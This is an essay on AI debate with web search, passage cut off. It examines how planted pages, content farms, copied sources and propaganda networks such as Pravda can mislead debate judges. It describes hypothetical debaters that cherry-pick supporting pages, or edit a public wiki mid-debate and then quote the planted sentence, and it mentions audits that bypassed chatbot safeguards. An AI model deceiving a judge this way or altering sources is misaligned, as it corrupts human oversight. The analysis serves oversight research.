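# Source quality and deliberate manipulation of the web pages available to AI debaters

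## AI debate with access to the web

In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the answer that seems right. The judge can be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters do. Researchers study debate because people increasingly need to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of debate as helping supervisors give good training signals, since a judge who can use a debate to identify the true answer can also reward it.

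In the best-known experiments, the debaters argue from a single text. Debaters that can search the web have far more material, and anyone who can publish a page can add to it. The outcome therefore depends partly on which pages exist, which ones the search tool returns and how much the judge trusts them.

### Why a judge might learn from two opposed experts

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end a judge decides who wins.

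One example is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska. A judge who hears only this cannot tell whether a better place exists. The other debater proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans that way until the first debater objects that the passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey all possible destinations or know anything about passports beforehand. Each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's last statement, so the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

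All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. They offer the claim as a hypothesis and add that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. It also depends on the opponent having something to refute a lie with. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a debater cannot get away with claims that its opponent can convincingly refute.

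In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments assign one answer to each debater, so one of them has to defend a false answer. When that debater has a search tool, it has to look for pages that support the false answer.

### Quotations from a fixed text

To test debate, researchers need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and the simplest way to get one is to withhold information from the judge. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value. When the dishonest debater had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The same judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly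 from six random pixels.

Michael and colleagues applied the idea to text, with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read, and argued over a hard question about it. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which the software highlighted. The judge therefore saw at most 1.8% of an average story per round. Fiction suits these experiments because nobody knows the answers beforehand. In 91% of the debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

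Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Their debates ran for three rounds, with 150 words per argument. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and as unverified if it did not, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, gave their judges nearly the same instruction. Debate has generally helped when the judge lacks the text, but Kenton and colleagues found mixed results on tasks where the judge isn't missing any text.

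The check guarantees only that the quoted words are in the text. A debater can still cut a sentence short or quote a character who is lying, but this risk is tolerable because the opponent has read the same story and can quote the next line.

The check also assumes that the text is reliable, which is harmless for fiction. If the question is whether the captain in a story betrayed the crew, the story alone determines the answer, so a match with the text is as good as a match with the facts. This is why Michael and colleagues can call certified quotations "ground-truth evidence". A web page about blood pressure, however, is somebody's report of what happens in people's arteries, and an exact match shows only that the page contains the quoted words, not that the report is accurate.

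Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They expected some questions to concern material too large to show a judge, up to "the whole internet", and suggested that debaters could reveal part of a web page, just as they reveal a pixel of an image. But they added that "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin. The condition holds for their example of an internet question, which article about cats is the best, because the question is about the articles themselves. For most questions that people would want to settle by searching the web, a page only reports the relevant facts, and the report may be mistaken or dishonest.

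### Replacing the text with the web

The maker of Belcarin, an imaginary supplement, falsely claims that it lowers blood pressure. One debater defends the claim, the other disputes it, and the judge has never heard of Belcarin. Both debaters can search the web and cite what they find. The set of pages available to them is the corpus, which replaces the story as their source of evidence.

Two experiments partly address this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had language models debate claims about COVID-19 and cite web addresses from a prepared pool of factual pages and misinformation. For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 Google Search results and had a language model expand the short extracts. They found plenty of factual sources, but to find misinformation they often had to search unreliable sites deliberately or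 look further down the results. This gave the honest side an advantage that Belcarin's critic could not count on. Thousands of scientists have written about COVID-19, whereas nearly everything about an obscure supplement may come from the people who sell it. Researchers call this a data void, in which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns mostly unreliable pages.

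The researchers, and not the debaters, chose the pages in that experiment. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, let the debaters search for themselves. One of their two debaters queries the live web and the other a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. Each query returns three documents, and after every round the debaters can write new queries in reply to each other. If they still disagree at the end, a third model decides. (The instructions ask the debaters to work towards agreement, so this is a gentler contest than the one over Belcarin.)

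The judge in Tool-MAD also receives a "faithfulness" score for each debater. A language model splits the debater's answer into separate statements and counts how many of them follow from the documents that the debater retrieved:

faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements

This works for the web roughly as the quotation check works for a story, and it has the same limitation. If the debater for Belcarin retrieves the maker's own page and repeats it accurately, every statement has support and the score is a perfect 1.

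### From page to judge

A false sentence about Belcarin has to pass through several steps before it can influence the judge, and different people are involved in each one.

Deliberate manipulation begins with a page that a search engine can find. Google Search works in three stages: crawling, in which programs discover and download pages; indexing, in which Google analyses and stores them; and serving, in which it matches them to a query. A site's owner decides what its pages contain, and may also be able to show AI systems content that human visitors never see, which is the subject of *A Whole New World* (2025). A state can run a group of sites under neutral-sounding names. Members of the public can add text without owning a site, since sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia accept posts or edits from almost anyone. Such text is called user-generated content.

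The debater has the most influence over the next step, the query. A search for the benefits of Belcarin will return different pages from a search for failed trials of Belcarin. In the AI search engines that *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes, a language model turns one question into several queries. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) counts the wording of the user's request among the things that an outside attacker cannot control. However, an attacker can guess the likely queries. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes an attacker who prepares pages for a cluster of related queries, including the follow-up searches that an AI system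 is likely to make.

The search tool answers each query with a ranked list. This ranking is central to retrieval, the step in which pages or passages reach the AI system, and search marketers work to influence it. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages or links so that a page ranks higher. The newer generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing pages so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or repeat them more often. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that every page ChatGPT cited had been retrieved by its own search. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while the properties of the pages themselves explained 2.8%. The AI systems' own rankings also almost never returned the pages that Google or Bing return, so a page about Belcarin that few people would find in an ordinary search might still reach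 a debater.

Each search result comes with a snippet, a short extract of the page. The debater can stop there or read further. OpenAI lists opening a page and searching within it as separate actions that its reasoning models can take. Some systems also process the results before using them. The search engines in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* summarize each page before they compose an answer, and Anthropic's newer models can write code that filters the results before the model reads them. Any of these steps may leave out a sentence the debater needs. If Belcarin's maker admits at the very bottom of its page that nobody has tested Belcarin in a proper trial, a debater that reads only the snippet may never learn this.

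The debater then chooses a passage to quote. Anthropic's tool limits the quoted text in a citation to 150 characters. A debater can use that space to report that blood pressure fell among people who took Belcarin, and there may be no room to add that it fell just as much among those who took a placebo. The opponent can supply the placebo result only by finding and opening the same page, whereas both debaters in the story experiments had the whole text from the start.

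The citation that follows shows the judge where the words came from, much as in WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that backed its answers with quotations from web pages, but it doesn't show what else the debater found. OpenAI notes that its models often consult more sources than they cite, and offers developers the complete list separately. If the debater for Belcarin opens ten pages, nine of them unfavourable, and cites only the tenth, a judge without that list won't know about the other nine.

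When the judge reads the debate, the last step, they may see only the quotation and the site's name, or they may also be able to follow the link, depending on the design. The linked page may differ from what the debater read, because developers who use OpenAI's tool can choose stored copies instead of live pages, and because the site owner can edit the page in the meantime. The debater can also make the source sound more authoritative than it is, for instance by presenting a shop's blog as a heart-health institute.

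### Four problems with the pages

A page can mislead a debate for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Some web pages are unintentionally wrong. For example, a health blogger might read about a study in rats and carelessly write that Belcarin lowers blood pressure. Such errors appear on both sides of most questions, and the debater arguing against Belcarin has a fair chance of tracing the claim back to the rat study.

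Other pages exist to make money. The maker sells Belcarin, and review sites earn a commission on each sale. Both can profit from a claim whether or not it is true, as long as it attracts visitors and buyers. The resulting errors tend to favor the supplement, because a page saying it does nothing would earn hardly any money. Sites also tend to copy one another, which can make a single sentence from the maker look like a conclusion that a dozen reviewers reached independently.

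A planted page is published so that others will find and cite a chosen claim. It may be written from the start for an AI debater or the debate's judge. Its author could be the maker of Belcarin or a hostile state with an interest in spreading bad medical advice. People who plant pages adapt to defences, unlike those who publish careless or commercial ones. For example, if judges come to prefer pages with references, new planted pages will include them.

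Finally, a debater might change the web. An ordinary search tool only reads pages, but AI agents that browse websites can also click buttons and fill in forms, as *A Whole New World* describes. The form may be a comment box or the edit page of a public wiki. Halfway through the debate, the debater for Belcarin could add a sentence to such a page to answer its opponent's last objection, and then quote that sentence. Software that checks quotations against the page would mark the quotation as verified.

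## What a citation shows when pages can be planted

Suppose the debater for Belcarin quotes a sentence from a web page and gives the address. The judge wants to know whether the page exists, whether it contains the quoted sentence, and whether the claim is true. Requiring a citation for every claim can settle the first two questions, because anyone can open the page and compare it with the debater's words. It doesn't settle the third, because anyone who plants a page about Belcarin will make sure that it loads and contains the claim.

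### Checking that the page exists and supports the claim

Language models sometimes cite pages that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in their answers. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links failed to load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. This problem is fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, confirmed broken links fell below 1% in all three.

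Misrepresented pages are more common. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that can search the web on 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums. A language model compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages and judged that the answer distorted its source in 30.6% of them. The researchers also graded whether each type of source suited the question, so a personal blog might pass for a cooking question but fail for a medical one. On this test, 27.1% of the citations failed.

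A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. GPT-5 distorted its sources in 42.3% of its citations but chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0%, while a Claude Haiku model distorted its sources in 12.3% and chose unsuitable ones in 30.1%. A judge who only compared quotations with pages would think Haiku far more reliable and would not notice that it relied on blogs.

Developers also use support as a training signal. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) reward their research model for citations that support its claims. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a grading model receives a question, a statement and the cited snippet, and rates whether the snippet supports the statement fully, partially or not at all. It gives the top rating when the statement and the snippet are almost identical. A debater could therefore get full marks by repeating a planted sentence, as with Tool-MAD's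 faithfulness score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats support and truth as separate questions and points out that an AI system can cite a real passage that an attacker planted.

### Why WebGPT's labelers judged support

OpenAI's researchers trained WebGPT from the language model GPT-3 and asked paid labelers to check the support for its answers (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). Labelers saw two answers to the same question, each with the quotations behind it. They were asked to rate the trustworthiness of each answer's references, mark how well each claim was supported, and then choose the better answer overall. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and the researchers collected around 21,500 of them. They used only the overall choice in training, so a labeler's doubts about a source could affect the model only by changing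 which answer the labeler preferred.

The instructions counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Labelers did not have to research whether it was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought "would have been difficult and subjective". They argue that it is much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true. Unambiguous instructions are also easier to write for judging support, which makes labelers agree more often. This is a good argument, because somebody who has never heard of Belcarin can compare a sentence with a paragraph in a minute or two, whereas finding out whether Belcarin lowers blood pressure might take a clinical trial.

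Labelers who do no research have to rate a source largely by its appearance and reputation. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure for WebGPT rewards models for cherry-picking references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They expected more capable models to make this worse, and raised the possibility that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reference. WebGPT sometimes relied on very poor sources. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

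They suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

### Supported answers that are false

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared how often a model's answers were supported by a quotation with how often they were true. The model, GopherCite, answers a question and backs the answer with an exact quotation from a page found through Google Search. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and had people rate the same answers in two ways. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. Raters who saw a list of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotation judged only 22.4% true.

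For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and the raters accepted it as support. Part of the gap comes from cases like this, where the source was a joke or described fiction. TruthfulQA is also deliberately hard, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Menick and colleagues' explanation of the Red Bull answer matters more for debate. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a model that has to quote something can't easily give the true answer. The debater arguing against Belcarin could have the same problem, since hardly anyone gains by publishing a page that says it doesn't work. A strict citation rule would then favor the false side, because only that side would have anything to cite.

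### How much one citation should change the judge's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this more precise. The figures here and below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds, giving Belcarin a 50% chance of working. Suppose also that a supporting page exists for 90% of true claims of this kind and for 10% of false ones. The rule is:

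odds after the citation = odds before × (chance of a supporting page if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds become nine to one and the judge should now be 90% confident that Belcarin works.

Now suppose people plant pages for false claims until 80% of those claims have a supporting page. The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and the same citation raises the judge's belief from 50% to only about 53%. The page about Belcarin may be identical in both cases, but it is weaker evidence in the second because a page like it would probably exist even if Belcarin did nothing.

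This also hurts honest debaters. If another supplement really does lower blood pressure, the debater defending it can also bring the judge's confidence only to 53%. A judge who accepts every claim that has a supporting page and rejects all others is right 90% of the time before the planting and 55% afterwards. A judge who doesn't know about the planting is even worse off, because they will remain 90% confident in claims that warrant only 53% confidence.

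Several of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful. Even odds are too high a starting point for the judge if most supplements don't work. A judge who starts at 10% should reach 50% after seeing the citation if no pages are planted, but only 11% if they are. The calculation also assumes that the debater finds a supporting page whenever one exists, and that all supporting pages are equally strong evidence. But a report of a large trial is much less likely than a blog post to exist for a false claim, so it should raise the judge's confidence more.

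The hardest assumption to defend is that the judge knows the two percentages. They differ between topics, and planted pages can change them quickly. A page that ranks well in an ordinary search may be decent evidence about COVID-19, but in a data void like Belcarin's, a single planted page can give an unsupported claim a citation.

### Three copies of the same page

Suppose that, in the world without planting, the debater cites three websites for Belcarin instead of one. A judge who treats the sites as independent multiplies the odds by nine for each one. The odds become 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to one, or about 99.9% confidence.

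That is correct only if each site had its own chance of getting the answer right or wrong. If the second and third sites simply copied the first, they would have repeated its answer whether or not it was true, so the judge should stay at 90%. Pages that repeat one source are said to have a common origin. Common origin combined with planting is worse, because the judge reaches 99.9% when the evidence justifies 53%. The attacker has to invent the claim only once, and the copies take almost no effort.

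Copying is common even when nobody intends to deceive. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cage, Herve and Viaud, 2019) traced stories through French online news and found that only 33% of the content was original. Other media reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, which leaves little time to check them.

Many real cases lie between pure copying and full independence. Suppose the second and third sites each have a 50% chance of copying the first, and otherwise check the claim themselves. If the claim is true, the probability that each supports it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Each extra site therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.7 instead of 9, and all three together justify about 96% confidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses the same approach to test language models, with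 exact Bayesian answers for four levels of dependence between reports from one source.

Consulting several AI systems doesn't avoid the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three AI agents that share a corpus or a search tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. If all three found the same page about Belcarin, their agreement mostly shows that they use similar searches.

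Even when nobody copied, "ten independent reports can repeat the same error, and one report can be right" (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026). For example, ten customers might start taking Belcarin after an unusually high blood pressure reading. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so most of them will probably get a lower reading next time even if the pills are useless. They may never have met or read each other's reviews, but their reports share a cause of error, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds that Belcarin works once for each report.

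### One page out of a hundred

The debater also decides which pages the judge sees. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difficulty with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favors heads?

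Even though the report is true, the answer depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. If they had decided in advance to report these three, whatever the result, the answer is 89%. If they wanted to suggest heads and would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, it is about 59%. If they listed every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the answer drops to 6%.

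A debater with a search tool is like the speaker who wants to suggest heads. If each page it reads has an independent 2% chance of supporting a false claim, the debater has about an 18% chance of finding at least one supporting page among ten, and about an 87% chance among 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Reading 100 pages is realistic for an AI system. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, a research agent that Rao and colleagues tested, gave an average of 113 web addresses per question.

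Suppose each page has a 30% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false. If the judge picks one page at random and it supports Belcarin, the ratio is 30 ÷ 2 = 15, and the judge should be 94% confident. If the debater picks the page after reading 100, it is almost certain to find support for a true claim and has an 87% chance of finding support for a false one. The judge should then be only about 54% confident, which is almost as low as in the planting example, even though nobody has planted any pages.

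The judge could recover much of what was lost by learning about the other 99 pages. With these figures, around 30 of the 100 pages would support a true claim, and around two would support a false one. The opponent has a motive to point out how few pages support the claim. Yudkowsky makes a similar case for courtrooms, where somebody has a reason to present each piece of evidence. He considers two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. Still, the opponent can report only the pages it finds, and a page that doesn't support the claim may not mention blood pressure at all, so it can be hard to tell whether it counts against Belcarin.

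The 2% figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Pages copy each other, so 100 pages might amount to only ten separate sources, and the debater's chance of finding support would be closer to 18% than 87%. But the debater searches for support rather than reading pages at random, and people who plant pages try to place them where such searches will find them. If this raises the chance per page from 2% to 10%, reading only 20 pages gives the debater an 88% chance of finding one it can use.

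## Content farms, imitation reference sites and propaganda networks

A false claim is more likely to have a web page supporting it when someone gains from publishing one. Some publishers want advertising income, while others want to promote a product or a reputation, or to gain political influence. Many now use AI to write their pages, so a few people can produce more text than a newspaper's whole staff.

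### Sites that earn money from advertising

A content farm is a site that publishes large amounts of cheaply produced text to attract search traffic or citations. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, calls a site an AI content farm if AI produces a substantial portion of its text, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. By March 2026 NewsGuard had identified 3,006 such sites, and the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. By June the count had reached 3,749, up from 49 in May 2023, according to *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026), a column in the Spanish newspaper La Región.

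The true number is probably much higher than NewsGuard's count. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, has found 15,000 AI-written news sites in French alone. NewsGuard runs detection software and has analysts confirm the results. Manach distrusts such software and instead checks who owns a site, how many articles each author publishes, and whether the author exists. Both counts also depend on how much effort goes into searching, so part of the growth may come from better searching.

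Most of the sites that Manach tracks exist to show advertisements. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues explain in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that companies often buy online advertising through automated systems that place ads regardless of a site's quality. In October 2025, for example, a content farm called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola, which doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to stop sponsoring it over the choice of halftime performer. The page carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies.

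Manach told Jordaan that some sites earned hundreds or thousands of dollars a day from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Two publishers made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. Readers spent a long time on its deceptive articles because they were checking them and writing complaints, and Google's algorithm wrongly counted this time as a sign of interest.

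Production costs are harder to find than earnings, but the volume of output suggests that each article costs very little. Manach has seen one SEO professional publish thousands of articles a day. A site that publishes 2,000 articles a day and earns $1,000 a day makes a profit only if each article costs less than 50 cents.

According to Manach, fewer than 300 operators launched over 75% of these sites, an average of more than 37 each. A debater who cites three French news sites may therefore be citing the same person three times, and the judge could not easily tell.

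A false story published to sell advertising can also become propaganda. According to NewsGuard, a content farm called CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the story, and it then spread to large American social media accounts.

### Selling a product or a reputation

The owner of a content farm doesn't usually care which claims attract visitors, but the maker of Belcarin needs people to believe one particular claim. It can publish that claim on its own site or pay to have it appear on a more respectable one. Manach found that two of the biggest French news publishers now sell GEO services, which aim to get AI chatbots to mention a brand. If the maker bought such a service, a debater might be able to quote praise for Belcarin from a site that the judge recognizes.

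Wikipedia attracts paid editing for the same reason. Partners at a London public relations firm ordered such edits, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026). The Bureau points out that chatbots and AI search summaries use Wikipedia as a key source. One of the two debaters in Tool-MAD searched only Wikipedia, which excludes content farms but not paid edits.

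### Political sites that pose as newspapers and think tanks

On September 15, 2026, somebody set up 37 websites, registering all but one within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat running for the US House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about candidate Sean McCann. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the unknown operator allowed AI companies' crawlers to copy the sites, which many news organizations forbid, and wrote many articles as questions and answers, a format that chatbots tend to cite.

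NPR then asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about the races, once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and Gemini never did. The sites didn't appear on the first page of Google's ordinary search results either. NPR also asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates, who get much less newspaper coverage, and ChatGPT cited one of the sites every time. A debater's chance of seeing such a page may therefore depend heavily on the search tool and on how much other material is available.

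The Beacon's articles linked to voting records and mainstream news reports to support their claims, and they were not necessarily false. The deception was mainly about the source. A reader might think that a local reporter had compared the candidates, when somebody had built the site to promote one of them. A judge who checked each fact in the articles could still miss this.

Governments use similar methods. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank, according to *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026). The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, none with a named author. Its essays were written by AI and meant to be picked up by chatbots, according to *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence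 AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026).

### The Pravda network

Much of the research on propaganda and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. It began in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025.

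The network publishes no original reporting. It copies and translates material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and NewsGuard has found 207 provably false claims on its sites. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, puts the network's output at more than three million articles a year. The nonprofit had earlier counted 20,273 articles every 48 hours. Because one operator runs all the sites and fills them with copied material, a claim that appears on 20 of them usually comes from a single source.

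The German broadcaster NDR examined the German-language site in 2026. It had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and 80% of its sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. In June 2026 it published about 100 articles a day, which, if both figures are right, is considerably fewer than its three-year average of more than 700 a day.

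Very few people read these articles. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, whereas the Russian state broadcaster RT had about 14.4 million. The American Sunlight Project found the sites so unpleasant to use that it suspected they were meant mainly for machines. That is reasonable, but the small audience might also mean that the operation is ineffective. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of articles would look impressive to a sponsor.

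### What Project 2026 planned and what exists

Leaked documents give better evidence of intent. The Social Design Agency is a Moscow company that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting disinformation directed by the Kremlin. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes Bloomberg's review of 73 of the company's files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. The company's plan, called Project 2026, was to build reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would influence both people and AI chatbots.

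Under a proposal for Armenia, the agency would copy Wikipedia, optimize the copy for search engines, track which pages attracted the most readers, and then insert Russian narratives into those pages. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The agency would host the site in Turkey to hide its origin. It expected the site to attract 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

A planning document for Germany stated that 200,000 web pages already existed, but didn't name the sites. The agency intended to edit 100 articles a month and to "train" six AI platforms a month with the edited articles. It's unclear what this training would involve, because outsiders don't control how a company trains its model. An imitation encyclopedia of this size could be hard to recognize, because 100 edits a month would alter at most 1,200 pages in a year, or 0.6% of the total. If the agency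 copied the rest from Wikipedia, a judge who opened a few pages at random would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

Some of what the documents describe did exist. Baker and Bengani used historical internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots were real and that almost all had used the same Russian address. They also found three sites, registered in January 2026, with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia articles on Armenia. The sites' internet provider suspended all three in June. A site for one of the supposed think tanks, the World Center for Strategic Studies, summarized a paper presented at a French research institute and added the claim, which was not in the paper, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis.

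Baker and Bengani report no case of a chatbot citing any of these sites. They could not check the figure of 200,000 German pages because they had no site names, and the agency that supplied it has an interest in appearing productive. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won the June election decisively despite Russian efforts to spread false stories about him. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, doubts that copies of the encyclopedia can succeed for long without many editors to keep them up to date.

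However, even an imitation encyclopedia with almost no readers and no long-term success could supply a quotation for one debate, as long as the search tool finds it before the provider takes it down.

### Why the audits disagree

Several audits have tested chatbots on false claims of this kind, but each measured something different, and their results seem hard to reconcile. NewsGuard found in 2025 that ten chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of their answers, while Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots supported such claims in only 5%. NDR found that chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false claims.

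| Audit | When | Questions | Systems | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Published March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda, each asked in three ways | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them from NewsGuard | 4 chatbots, in two countries | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
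| NDR, as reported by Centrum.cz | 2026 | 30 queries | Chatbots | Citing Pravda | 2 of 30 queries |
| NPR | July 2026 | 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, each asked in two ways | 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunking | About a quarter of 180 answers |

How often chatbots repeat false claims depends heavily on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim once neutrally, once as though it were true, and once while posing as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. In a later audit, conducted in May 2026 for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated false claims in 15% of answers to ordinary questions and 38% of answers to hostile ones, according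 to La Región.

The scoring differs too. If a chatbot reported that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network but advised readers to treat the report with caution, NewsGuard would count this as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues would count it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's stricter rule has some merit. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

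Also, a chatbot that repeats a claim spread by Pravda may have found it elsewhere. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (about 12%) linked to a false story on one of the network's sites, and some of those answers debunked the claim. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited the network. Almost all the citations of the network came from Microsoft's Copilot, which usually didn't endorse the claims. The 33% figure is therefore a poor measure of the network's influence, although it shows that many chatbots in early 2025 handled these claims badly.

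NewsGuard regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating such claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But the chatbots had mostly become more willing to answer, as the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero over the same year. If the remaining answers were all correct, correct answers rose too, from 51% to 65%. In January 2026, the share of answers repeating false claims was just over 28%. The claims also change from one audit to the next, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

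NPR's July 2026 test is the most useful of these for judging whether AI has made the problem worse, because it included ordinary search engines. The search engines sometimes returned a first page on which every relevant result repeated a false claim. The chatbots failed to challenge a false claim less often than that, and they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at roughly the same rate as the search engines listed them. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

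None of these audits tested debate. The chatbots were presumably trying to answer correctly, so the audits measured how often they repeated or cited propaganda by accident. A debater assigned the false answer would look for propaganda on purpose, and would need to find only one page.

### An estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The American Sunlight Project tried to turn such rates into a number of people affected. It estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The calculation has four steps:

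1. It multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, according to the 2025 Reuters Digital News Report. This gives the number of news-related visits, on the assumption that each of these people visits once a month.
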